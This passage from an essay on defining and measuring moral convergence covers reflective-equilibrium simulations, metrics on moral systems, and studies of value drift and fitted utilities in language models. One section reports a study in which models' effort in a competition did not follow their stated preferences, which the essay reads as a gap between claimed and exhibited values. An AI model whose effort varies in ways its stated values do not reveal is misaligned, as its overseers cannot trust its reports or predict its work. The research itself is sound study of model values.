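
A theory that just lists her three judgments fits them almost perfectly, but it loses more in systematicity than it gains in account. Rosa therefore adopts No Killing and reconsiders her commitments:

| Commitments | Account | Faithfulness | Score |
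|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, not Switch, Bridge, No Killing | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| Judge, Bridge, No Killing | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| Judge, Switch, Bridge, No Killing | 0.938 | 1 | 0.966 |
| Judge, Switch, Bridge | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |

She reverses her judgment about Switch. Her theory now matches her commitments exactly and has a single principle, so nothing more changes, and she has reached a full equilibrium.

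This result depends on the weights. Suppose Sam starts with the same three judgments as Rosa but uses weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, which Freivogel also tries in his simulations. The list of three judgments scores 0.972 as a theory and No Killing scores 0.951, so Sam keeps all three judgments and rejects No Killing. This is also a full equilibrium. Rosa and Sam began with the same judgments, knew the same arguments and made no mistakes, yet they disagree about whether the bystander may divert the trolley.

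Even identical weights can lead to different results. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, a principle p implies a, b, c and not-d, while a principle q implies c, d, e and not-b. A person who starts by accepting a, b, c, d and e has equally good reasons to build a theory around p or q. The program chooses between them at random, and the two possible endpoints have only one of the seven sentences, c, in common.

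### Similar views and compatible views

To compare two people, Freivogel uses a symmetric version of the Hamming distance. It adds 2 for each sentence on which they have opposite verdicts and 1 for each sentence on which only one of them has a verdict. He divides the total by 2n, so the distance runs from 0 to 1, and defines *similarity* as 1 minus the distance. The distance is a metric, and it weights the two kinds of difference in the same proportions as the Kemeny distance. Rosa and Sam have opposite verdicts on two of the four sentences, so their similarity is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

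*Compatibility* is a yes-or-no matter. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could accept everything in both without contradiction, given the arguments. Compatible views can be far apart, and incompatible ones can be close:

| Two sets of commitments | Compatible? | Distance | Distance after adding all consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| {No Killing} and {Switch} | no | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| {No Killing} and {Judge, not Switch, Bridge} | yes | 0.50 | 0.125 |

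Someone who accepts only No Killing is committed to everything in {Judge, not Switch, Bridge}, but under this distance she is further from that set than from {Switch}, even though {Switch} contradicts her principle. Adding the consequences of each set gives a more sensible order. People in full equilibrium have already added them, but people at the start of reflection may not have, so comparing similarity before and after reflection partly means comparing sets that may lack their consequences with sets that include them.

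If we gave compatible pairs of people a distance of 0 and incompatible pairs a distance of 1, the triangle inequality would fail. This is because a person with no commitments is compatible with everyone whose views are consistent, including people who contradict each other.

Adding consequences also doesn't prevent double counting. Rosa and Sam disagree about Switch and No Killing, but anyone who accepts Switch has to reject No Killing, so it is debatable whether they have two disagreements or one. If we add ten variations on the switch case, with different numbers of workmen, and each person treats them all like the original, the distance between Rosa and Sam rises from 0.5 to 24/28, or 0.86. If we instead add ten variations on the judge case, about which they agree, the distance falls to 4/28, or 0.14. As with the ten motorway routes, the distance changes even though nobody has changed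 their mind. Compatibility doesn't have this problem, because a single contradiction makes two views incompatible and adding more doesn't affect the result.

### Three tests of convergence

Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each about seven sentences. The sentences are just letters with no content, connected by arguments. For each set, he generated two random sets of initial commitments, which gave 26,000 starting points, and he used the same weights as Rosa's. He counted only full equilibria, on the grounds that other endpoints still leave room for improvement. At least one full equilibrium was reachable from 13,621 of the starting points, and exactly one from 10,440 of these.

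In 2,444 pairs of starting points, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium. Both led to the same one in 648 of these pairs (27%).

To examine whether people reach compatible views, Freivogel took pairs of starting points where both led to at least one full equilibrium, and compared every endpoint of one with every endpoint of the other. The starting points were compatible in 7% of the 7,368 comparisons, and the endpoints in 31%.

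The median similarity between people's views was slightly higher at the endpoints than at the starting points, and the increase was greatest for pairs that began far apart. Mean similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

The same simulations therefore show that people seldom reach the same view but much more often reach compatible ones, and that their views become slightly more similar.

The rise in compatibility overstates how much people moved towards each other, because some of it must come from people resolving contradictions in their own views. A starting point that contradicts itself is incompatible with everything, which Freivogel says partly explains the low initial figure, whereas full equilibria never contradict themselves. Reflection also made 17% of the compatible starting pairs incompatible. This happens when the only theories that cover both people's commitments are unsystematic, so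 each person chooses a simpler theory and the two theories conflict.

Similarity can also rise without any new agreement. If two people have opposite verdicts on all seven sentences and both stop having a view on five of them, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.71.

### Many starting points and few endpoints

A harsher version of the objection is that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 random sets of arguments and started the model from all 2,186 possible non-empty sets of commitments for each. In the median case, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and there were only 22 different endpoints.

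But in all 30 cases, every sentence was accepted in some endpoint, and so was its negation. Reflection ruled out most combinations of judgments but no individual judgment. The possible endpoints of a single starting point, though, included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 runs. Freivogel also argues that people who reach drastically different views should doubt that they are in equilibrium and revise further. That may well be right, but the people in this model never learn what anyone else thinks.

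The results also depend on the weights:

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Same endpoint | Compatible, before and after | Mean similarity, before and after | Median number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 | 33 |
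| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 | 55 |

The more weight people give to systematicity, the fewer endpoints there are. Freivogel thinks systematicity drives agreement in the model, and its definition supports him. Any theory with one principle gets the maximum systematicity score, and seven sentences and their negations provide at most 14 such theories. People who care a lot about simplicity therefore have few theories to settle on. This is a reason to expect some convergence among people who want simple theories, but it would not persuade someone who thinks morality consists of many separate duties. Both people in each row also use the same weights, and the example of Rosa and Sam shows what can happen when they don't.

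### Ten people and one rule

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion with another model, in which people think about one case at a time. A case is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, for example, the rule accepts the central case and the five cases that differ from it in one feature.

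A person's state is her rule and three lists: the cases she has accepted, those she has rejected and those she has yet to classify. For some cases, she has an intuition that she should accept or reject them. If she has no intuition about a case, or her intuition agrees with her rule, she classifies the case by the rule. If her intuition conflicts with the rule, she can change the rule's central case or its tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. She never reverses earlier classifications, so any new rule has to fit all of them. She is in equilibrium when she has classified every case and her rule fits all her verdicts.

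Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who all reach equilibrium but never communicate. They measured convergence by counting the different equilibria in each group, so 1 means complete agreement and 10 means no two people agree. There are 32 × 4 = 128 possible equilibria if we exclude rules that accept everything or nothing.

When ten people started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. That is no better than chance, since picking at random from the 128 equilibria would give about 9.7. Starting with the same rule helped, but people still moved apart, more so when more cases came with intuitions. This happens in the model because each conflict between an intuition and a rule also requires a choice about how to respond, and different choices add up. The result is surprising if we think of intuitions as evidence, which ought to bring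 people together.

People who usually changed their tolerance stayed closer together than people who usually changed their central case, because there are fewer tolerances to choose from. Groups did well when everyone had the same starting rule, habits for handling conflicts, view of which features matter most, number of intuitions and order of considering the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share all this. They also tried intuitions with a pattern, in which every case that seemed acceptable had a certain feature. The pattern noticeably reduced the number of equilibria only when a tenth of the cases or fewer came with intuitions.

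### Why the two studies differ in tone

Much of the contrast comes from how the studies measure convergence. Counting different equilibria is like using a metric that puts all different states at distance 1. Suppose one person's rule has the central case YYYYY and another's has YYYYN, both with a tolerance of 0.8. Each rule accepts every case except the exact opposite of its central case, so the two people agree about 30 of the 32 cases but still count as having different equilibria. By the same standard, Freivogel's results look discouraging too, since 73% of his pairs with unique endpoints did not reach the same one.

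To check for near misses, Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted two rules as overlapping substantially if they had the same tolerance and their central cases differed in at most two features. They found that most did not overlap this much. But this test ignores how far the rules' verdicts agree. With a tolerance of 0.8, even the rules centred on YYYYY and NNNNN differ about only two cases, although their central cases are as far apart as possible. Two people can therefore be close in their judgments and distant in their principles, so anyone defining a state that contains both must decide how much each counts.

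The studies also use different baselines. Freivogel starts with random pairs, most of them incompatible, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's main results concern people who start with the same rule and can only move apart.

The models also differ. In Freivogel's simulations, people survey all possible theories at once and prefer simple ones, which draws them towards a few endpoints. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's people see one case at a time, and none of their rules is simpler than another. They also can't correct early mistakes, because Baumgaertner and Lassiter ban reversals to make sure that everyone reaches an equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications favour the method. The ban does make it easier for each person to reach an equilibrium, but it may make agreement between people harder, because differences caused by the order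 in which they happen to see cases become permanent. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge a trade-off of this kind and warn against using the two models to judge each other.

### Larger topics and people who talk

Seven sentences are very few. When the philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer applied reflective equilibrium to a principle about precaution, she needed more than a hundred elements, which would allow over 10⁴⁷ possible sets of commitments. Freivogel expects unique endpoints to be even rarer for topics of that size, because there would be more ties. Full equilibria might be rarer too. In his dissertation, *Virtuously Circular* (2023), Freivogel compared topics with six to nine sentences and found that the share of the best endpoints that were full equilibria tended to fall slightly as topics grew. Results about full equilibria may therefore apply to few people thinking about realistic questions.

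Random arguments are another limitation, because real moral topics have more structure. Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, adds some structure and uses 17 sentences. To make this feasible, he lets people change only one sentence at a time. (Without this restriction, 20 sentences would already require a computer to compare about 3.5 billion sets of commitments at a single step.)

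Lohse studies Rawls's hope that people with different moral doctrines could all accept one conception of justice. His topics consist of four doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one conception of justice. People start with some of the everyday judgments, and in 70,000 runs they ended up accepting the conception 34.7% of the time. The figure was 74.5% when all four doctrines implied the conception, and zero when none had a logical connection to it. Lohse recognises that the model's setup nearly guarantees the zero, because nobody starts with political judgments that could support the conception directly. His measure is useful because it requires agreement on only one sentence, so a society could meet it while its members stayed far apart on everything else.

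None of these simulations includes conversation. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) describes a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which people announce how they have classified each case, and others treat these announcements as precedents. Groups that communicated more were more likely to settle on the same rule. This makes shared equilibrium look more achievable, but it also changes what we can infer from agreement, since people who follow precedents may agree only because they listened to the same early speakers.

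Brun and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Folke Tersman's proposal that people should not start from moral judgments that equally well-placed people reject. If Rosa and her peers disagreed about Switch from the beginning, none of them could start from a judgment about it. Radically different endpoints would then be less likely. The drawback, which Tersman accepts, is that with fewer judgments to account for, more theories fit equally well, and people have to choose between them on other grounds.

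## Moral systems as patterns of response

Rosa's theory and the weight she gives to simplicity are hard for others to discover, but what she does in a particular case is easier to observe. In *Social choice using moral metrics*, Kenneth Halpern (2021) treats the moral system of a person, group or institution as a black box that receives situations and gives responses. (He is not the Halpern who wrote *Belief Revision* with Friedman.) Its value state is a table of probabilities P(r | s), the chance of each response r in each situation s. The table allows for people who don't always respond to the same situation in the same way, and it doesn't include their reasons.

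Statisticians have general-purpose metrics for such tables, including the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures roughly how easily samples would reveal which of two sources they came from. Halpern thinks it would be uninformative here because it ignores what the responses mean. Suppose a judge always fines shoplifters $100. By this metric, a colleague who always fines them $101 is as far from her as one who always sends them to prison for life, since a single ruling is enough to distinguish either colleague from her. Halpern also rejects *edit distance*, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one written response into another. Raising a fine from $1,000 to $9,000 takes one edit, while raising it from $9,999 to $10,000 takes five.

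He asks the modeller for two inputs instead. The first is a weight P(s) for each situation, and the weights add up to 1. A weight can reflect how often the situation occurs, how important it is, or both. If judges' cases are weighted only by frequency, parking offences will far outweigh murders. The second input is a distance between responses.

### Fines and jail terms

Halpern's main example is a sentence that consists of a fine and a jail term. He measures the distance between fines in dollars. For jail terms, he supposes that every doubling counts the same, so going from one year to two is as far as going from ten to twenty. (He calls this an unlikely view and uses it only as an illustration.) If one doubling is worth $20,000, the distance between a fine of f with p years in jail and a fine of f′ with p′ years is

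d = √((f − f′)² + (20,000 × log₂(p/p′))²).

A fine of $5,000 with four years in jail differs from a fine of $30,000 with one year by $25,000 and two doublings of the jail term. If each doubling counts as $20,000, the distance is √(25,000² + 40,000²), or about $47,000. If each extra year counted as $20,000 instead, the distance would be $65,000, and going from ten years to twenty would be ten times as far as going from one to two. Counting doublings also puts a sentence without jail infinitely far from any sentence with it, as log ratios did for weights of zero. To avoid this, Halpern suggests adding 1 to each jail term before taking the logarithm.

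He thinks people are more likely to agree about distances between responses than about distances between whole moral systems. That is plausible for fines. But for prison sentences, someone who thinks punishment should inflict deserved suffering may want to measure distance in years, while someone who cares about deterrence may think the first year matters most. Moral disagreement can therefore affect the distances between responses too.

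### Two ways to combine the inputs

From the distance between single responses, the modeller derives a distance D between probability distributions over responses, for example the Wasserstein distance. Halpern then offers two ways to compare moral systems f and g, where f(s) is the distribution of f's responses in situation s:

- average the distances, D₁(f, g) = Σ P(s) D(f(s), g(s));
- compare the averages, D₂(f, g) = D(Σ P(s) f(s), Σ P(s) g(s)).

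Suppose two judges hear equal numbers of theft and fraud cases. Judge Frost jails every thief and fines every fraudster, and Judge Park does the reverse. Let the distance between the jail term and the fine be 1. The judges are 1 apart on theft and 1 apart on fraud, so D₁ is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. But both jail half the people they sentence and fine the other half, so D₂ is 0 even though they disagree about every case.

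D₂ is therefore only a pseudometric, while D₁ is a metric whenever D is. D₂ has the advantage of needing only totals, such as how many people each judge jailed in a year, which are sometimes all a court publishes.

### Claims, conduct and aspirations

Halpern allows one person to have several moral systems: the one she claims, the one she exhibits and the one she believes in or aspires to. He calls the distances between them her *hypocrisies*. The distance from claims to conduct is hypocrisy in the usual sense. He calls the distance from claims to aspirations "superficial hypocrisy", and relates the distance from conduct to aspirations to the courage of one's convictions.

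Suppose Nadia usually orders meat in restaurants, sees nothing wrong with it and says so. She then accepts an argument that eating meat is wrong. Her brother has never eaten meat, never claimed to and never wanted to. If ordering meat and not ordering it are 1 apart, the distance between two people is the gap between their probabilities of ordering it. Nadia's distance from her brother is then simply her own probability:

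| Nadia's probability of ordering meat | Before the argument | After |
|---|---|---|
| what she claims | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| what she does | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| what she aspires to | 0.9 | 0 |

Her aspirations now match her brother's exactly, her claims have moved most of the way towards his, and her conduct has barely moved. All three of her hypocrisies were zero before the argument and are now 0.5 between claims and conduct, 0.2 between claims and aspirations, and 0.7 between conduct and aspirations.

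Philosophers who ask whether reflection converges usually have aspirations in mind, and so does Yudkowsky when he asks what people would wish for if they knew more. The argument seems to have changed Nadia's values even though she still orders steak. But conduct is the easiest of the three to observe and aspirations are the hardest, and Halpern sets aside the question of how to find out what a person claims or aspires to. A shrinking gap between conduct and aspirations also doesn't show which of them changed, since Nadia could close hers by giving up meat or by deciding that the argument was bad after all.

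By the triangle inequality, the distance between two people's aspirations can differ from the distance between their claims by at most the sum of their superficial hypocrisies. Surveys of people's claims are therefore good enough if people are nearly honest about their aspirations. Halpern also suggests measuring the gap between claims and conduct in public figures, whose votes or rulings are on record, and using the results to estimate how large it might be in other people. He admits that this would involve substantial selection bias.

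### Moral trajectories

Halpern assumes that a person's responses settle into stable frequencies whatever state she starts in. This lets him estimate a table of probabilities from observations, but it rules out lasting changes of mind, so he relaxes the assumption to study a *moral trajectory*. He divides the observations into batches, such as a judge's sentencing decisions in each year, and estimates one moral system per batch. The distances between successive systems show how fast the judge's moral system is changing.

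A judge's values must change little within a batch. If she jails every thief until her values change in July and jails none afterwards, her record for the year looks like that of a judge who decides by tossing a coin.

Small batches create the opposite problem. Suppose a judge has a fixed 50% chance of jailing each thief and hears 25 theft cases a year. Chance alone will change the share she jails by an average of about 11 percentage points from one year to the next, so her position in the state space will appear to keep changing.

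Halpern also proposes looking for correlations between two judges' trajectories. To test for convergence, a researcher should measure the distance between the two judges each year. Correlating their step sizes is not enough, because judges who both change a lot in the same years will have correlated step sizes even if one is becoming harsher and the other more lenient.

### Value drift during training

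Language models suit this framework unusually well. Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each time with no memory of its earlier answers, and estimate the probabilities directly. They can also save copies of a model during training and question each one.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures the values of four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families by their answers to 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. It collects five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimates the probabilities that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. A model's value state on a topic is these three probabilities, each averaged over the model's answers on that topic. *Drift magnitude* is the change in one of these averages between two saved copies of the model. Half the sum of the absolute changes in all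 three is the total variation distance between the two value states. *Drift time* is the share of training that passes before one of the averages gets close to its highest or lowest value.

The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the result depended on the examples. When one Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly reaching its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

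The next stage was preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues report minimal drift at this stage with standard data, which they attribute to both answers in a pair usually taking a similar stance. "Minimal" seems to understate the drift, because one of the three training algorithms raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. The researchers then made pairs with opposite stances and marked the supportive answer as better. The probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.53 under the DPO algorithm, by 0.15 under SimPO and not at all under PPO.

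Halpern's second method averages over all the questions on a topic before comparing, and it has the same weakness. A model that went from welcoming refugees and opposing work visas to the reverse might show no drift on immigration. This kind of change is also not reflection, since these models only adjusted to text that someone else had chosen. The models that rewrote their own instructions in Stroganov's experiment came closer to reflection.

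### Utilities fitted to choices

*Utility Engineering* uses a list of utilities for 500 outcomes as the value state. The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities so that the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x's average utility is higher by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

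The researchers compared different models and also changed the utilities of one. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a large model play six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from US census data. They then trained a smaller Llama model on the assembly's votes. The smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on pairs of outcomes it had not trained on. The distance between them, measured as the share of pairs in disagreement (like a rescaled swap distance), fell from 0.27 to 0.09.

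Such utilities may not motivate a model to do anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to enter essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations in a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

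| Comparison | How often the first entry won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| explicit appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, although the second shows that the models could have done better work. In Halpern's terms, this looks like a gap between claimed and exhibited values. The test is narrow, though, because a professional translator might work equally hard for a charity she likes and one she doesn't. *Utility Engineering* also had models answer open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities predict some behaviour beyond choices between A and B, but evidently not how hard a model will work.

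### Answers to surveys

Researchers who compare models with people usually take the distribution of answers to survey questions as the value state. The right distance depends on whether the answers have an order. If they do, the Wasserstein distance puts "strongly agree" nearer to "agree" than to "strongly disagree". A common alternative, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is the square root of the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their half-and-half mixture. It is symmetric and always finite, but it treats all different answers as equally different. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the Wasserstein distance for this reason. However, the answers to many survey questions have no natural order. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) count only about 40% of the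 questions in OpinionQA, a widely used set of US survey questions, as clearly ordered.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, use Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation for the rest, and average over 193 questions from the World Values Survey. This is Halpern's first method with equal weights. To make a small model answer like a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, they either instructed it to do so or used a version trained on Reddit posts from the group. The trained versions came closer to the real answers for eight of the ten groups.

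But an average over questions doesn't capture which answers go together. Suppose half of one town supports both a carbon tax and a new motorway, and the other half supports neither. In a second town, half the people support only the tax and the other half support only the motorway. Both proposals have 50% support in both towns, so the average distance between the towns is zero, although their politics would be very different.

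Williams and colleagues therefore also calculated how strongly the groups' average answers to each pair of questions were correlated, and compared this pattern with the human one. The match was 0.16 for the instructed model and 0.09 for the trained versions, so the order reversed. Two random halves of the human data matched at 0.999, which means that both methods did badly. (The reversal is not complete, since the trained versions were slightly better by the typical size of the error in each correlation.)

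### How much of the state belongs to the test

Answers depend on the questions, their wording and the options on offer, so a measured value state may partly reflect the test. This is the main objection to treating patterns of response as values, and a good deal of evidence supports it.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compares what 24 models claim to value with what they choose. It ranks 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, once by asking each model which of two values it prefers and once by recording which values win in 3,000 dilemmas. How well the two rankings match depends on which answers the researchers allow. For one large Llama model, the Spearman correlation, which compares positions in the rankings, was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions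 about values. When models could answer this way in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they seldom picked a side.

Mahajan and colleagues leave the neutral answers out of their rankings. A distance that accounts for ties and gaps could use these answers, treating "equal preference" as a tie and "depends" as something like a gap.

The format of the question can also change which model's answers are closest to people's. Merzlyakova and colleagues put 158 survey questions about gender to three small models, which chose from a list of answers in one format, rated their agreement with each answer in another, and wrote freely in the third. A Mistral model's answers were the closest to the American public's when it chose from a list or wrote freely, and the furthest when it gave ratings. A Gemma model showed the reverse pattern.

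The measured distance also depends on how the analyst configures the language model. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compares simulated and human answers to a questionnaire about whether the world is just. Across configurations, the Wasserstein distance between them mostly fell between 0.04 and 0.36. Two halves of the human data were 0.05 apart, so depending on the configuration, an analyst could find the simulation as close as a second human sample or seven times as far away. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) argues that without a baseline of this kind, it is hard to tell whether a distance is large.

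By contrast, *Utility Engineering* reports that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it were highly correlated across seven languages and across changes in spelling, phrasing and option labels. Some models tended to pick the same letter, "A" or "B", whenever they had no clear preference. The paper corrected for this by averaging over both orders of the options, which turned these answers into even splits and made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But all these variations still forced the model to choose one of two outcomes, and Mahajan and colleagues' results suggest that forcing a choice matters more than the wording.

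One could answer the objection by treating the format as part of the situation. The same question asked with a list of answers and with free text then counts as two situations, and a difference between the responses is a fact about the model. This fits Halpern's framework, but someone must decide how much weight to give each format.

Another option is to use the same test every time and hope that its influence cancels out when we measure change. That works only if the test affects every value state in the same way, and the reversal between Mistral and Gemma shows that it may not. The same problem could arise for one model at two stages of training. Before fine-tuning, a model tends to continue a text instead of answering a question, so Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to their questions to prompt an answer. Some of the early drift they measured may come from the model learning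 how to answer questions.

People can change in this way too. Someone who has spent ten years in philosophy seminars may respond differently to a trolley case partly because she has learned to ignore details that the question leaves out, such as whether the workmen could jump clear. To distinguish this from a change in her values, a researcher could present the same choice as a trolley case, a news story and a decision at work, and check whether her answers had changed in all three.

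## How the choice of distance decides what counts as convergence

A researcher with a perfect yearly record of two people's values would still need to define convergence before she could say whether they were converging. Let xₜ and yₜ be their value states after t years of reflection, and let d be a metric on the state space. Convergence could then mean at least four things.

- *Settling*. One person's trajectory approaches a limit x*, so that d(xₜ, x*) shrinks to zero.
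- *Drawing together*. The distance between the two people, d(xₜ, yₜ), shrinks to zero.
- *Reaching the same endpoint*. Both people settle, and on the same limit.
- *Compatibility*. From some year on, someone could accept everything in both people's views without contradiction. If both people settle, this is a claim about their endpoints.

If two people's values converge to the same endpoint x*, the distance between them also shrinks to zero, because d(xₜ, yₜ) is at most d(xₜ, x*) + d(x*, yₜ) and both of these terms shrink to zero. The converse holds only if at least one person's values settle. For example, the distance between two friends who read the same books and argue every evening could shrink to zero while both keep changing their minds forever.

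Engineers have separate names for these properties. Zamani and Tabuada (2010), in *Backstepping design for incremental stability*, explain that ordinary stability concerns how a system's trajectories behave relative to a resting point or one particular trajectory, while *incremental stability* concerns how arbitrary trajectories behave relative to each other. If one of two trajectories stays at a resting point, incremental stability reduces to ordinary stability under mild conditions, according to *A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis* (2012).

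Compatibility implies none of the other three. Suppose Amir always thinks that torture is wrong, and every year he adopts or drops the view that people must keep trivial promises. Beth's only moral view is that governments should tax carbon. They never contradict each other, but Amir never settles, so they can't reach the same endpoint or draw together under any metric. If Amir settled the question of promises, he and Beth would both have endpoints, but different ones. This is why Freivogel had to count shared endpoints and compatible endpoints separately.

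### Three pairs of trajectories

Chloe and Dmitri assign utilities to three outcomes, x, y and z. After t years, Chloe's utilities are (1, 1/t, 0) and Dmitri's are (1, −1/t, 0). For the same outcomes, Esme's utilities are (1, 1 − 1/t, 0) and Felix's are (1, 1/t, 0).

| Years | Chloe and Dmitri: gap on y | Chloe and Dmitri: swap distance | Esme and Felix: gap on y | Esme and Felix: swap distance |
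|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

Chloe's and Dmitri's utilities both converge to (1, 0, 0). But from the second year on, Chloe ranks y above z and Dmitri ranks z above y, so their rankings are always one swap apart. After 100 years, either of them would concede the choice between y and z for about an extra 1% chance of getting x. If y and z are two designs for a town hall and x is a cure for malaria, they practically agree, but if they only ever vote on the town hall, their votes will cancel out at every election.

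Esme and Felix had identical utilities, (1, ½, 0), in the second year. From then on, both rank x first, y second and z last, so they still agree completely if we compare only their rankings. But the gap between their utilities for y grows towards 1. From the third year on, they also choose differently, as Anna and Ben did after ten years of reflection. Given a choice between y for certain and a fair coin toss between x and z, Esme takes y and Felix takes the toss.

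On the circle of expected-utility preferences, each strict ranking occupies an arc of 60°. Chloe and Dmitri approach the same border from opposite sides, so the angle between them shrinks towards zero, but the border always separates them. Esme and Felix move towards opposite ends of a single arc, so the angle between them grows towards 60°.

Rankings can also be misleading about where someone is heading. Chloe always ranks y above z, but the utilities she is approaching make them equally good. Esme is approaching a tie between x and y, and Felix a tie between y and z. The Kemeny distance between the rankings at their endpoints is therefore 2, although it was 0 in every year from the second on. (Utilities can be misleading too, as when Anna's approached indifference while her preferences stayed the same.)

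The third pair, Gita and Hans, weigh fairness against freedom. After t years, Gita gives fairness 2ᵗ times as much weight as freedom, and Hans gives it 2ᵗ⁺¹ times as much.

| Years | Gita's ratio | Hans's ratio | Gap in ratios | Gap in logarithms (base 2) | Gap in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 32 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.0005 |

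The gap between Gita and Hans grows without limit when measured in ratios, stays constant in logarithms and shrinks to zero in shares. All three measures are metrics, and they use the same information about Gita and Hans.

### What mathematics leaves open

If the state space is finite, the choice of metric matters less. Every metric then has a smallest positive distance, so a distance can shrink to zero only by becoming exactly zero. A person settles when she stops changing, and two people draw together when they are in the same state from some year on. All metrics therefore agree about settling, drawing together and reaching the same endpoint. (Pseudometrics need not agree, because someone can keep moving for ever between states at distance zero.)

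Even on a finite space, two people can move closer under one metric and farther apart under another. Suppose two people rank five options and at first differ only on the order of the top two. Years later they agree on those but put the bottom three in opposite orders. The swap distance between them has risen from 1 to 3. The top-difference distance, which adds 2 for each menu from which they choose differently, has fallen from 16 to 8 because there are now four such menus instead of eight.

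This is a bigger problem than it may seem, because no one reflects forever. Any real record of two people's values covers a limited number of years, and if the values still differ at the end, the record can show only whether they have moved closer together.

On an infinite space, whether one person's views converge can also depend on the metric. Suppose Ines is always certain how much a chicken's pain matters compared with a human's, but her number falls from 0.6 to 0.55, then to 0.525, and so on towards 0.5. By total variation, certainty in one number is at distance 1 from certainty in any other, so she never gets nearer to certainty in 0.5, the view she seems to be approaching.

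*On the geometry of weak convergence without total variation convergence* (2026) contrasts total variation with the *Lévy–Prokhorov distance*, which, like the Wasserstein distance, takes into account how close the hypotheses are to each other. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance between P and Q is the smallest δ such that, for every set of hypotheses, the set's probability under P is at most δ more than the probability under Q of all hypotheses within δ of the set, and the same holds with P and Q swapped. For Ines, this distance falls from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025 and so on towards zero, so she does settle by Lévy–Prokhorov. This distance is never larger than total variation, so anyone who settles by total variation also settles by Lévy–Prokhorov.

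Metrics with the same topology agree by definition about which trajectories settle and where, but they can disagree about who draws together, as they do for Gita and Hans. Ratios, logarithms and shares all define the same topology on the positive ratios, so if someone's ratio of fairness to freedom approaches 3 by one of these measures, it does so by all three. But Gita and Hans do not approach any ratio, and the topology does not determine whether the gap between two people closes when neither of them settles.

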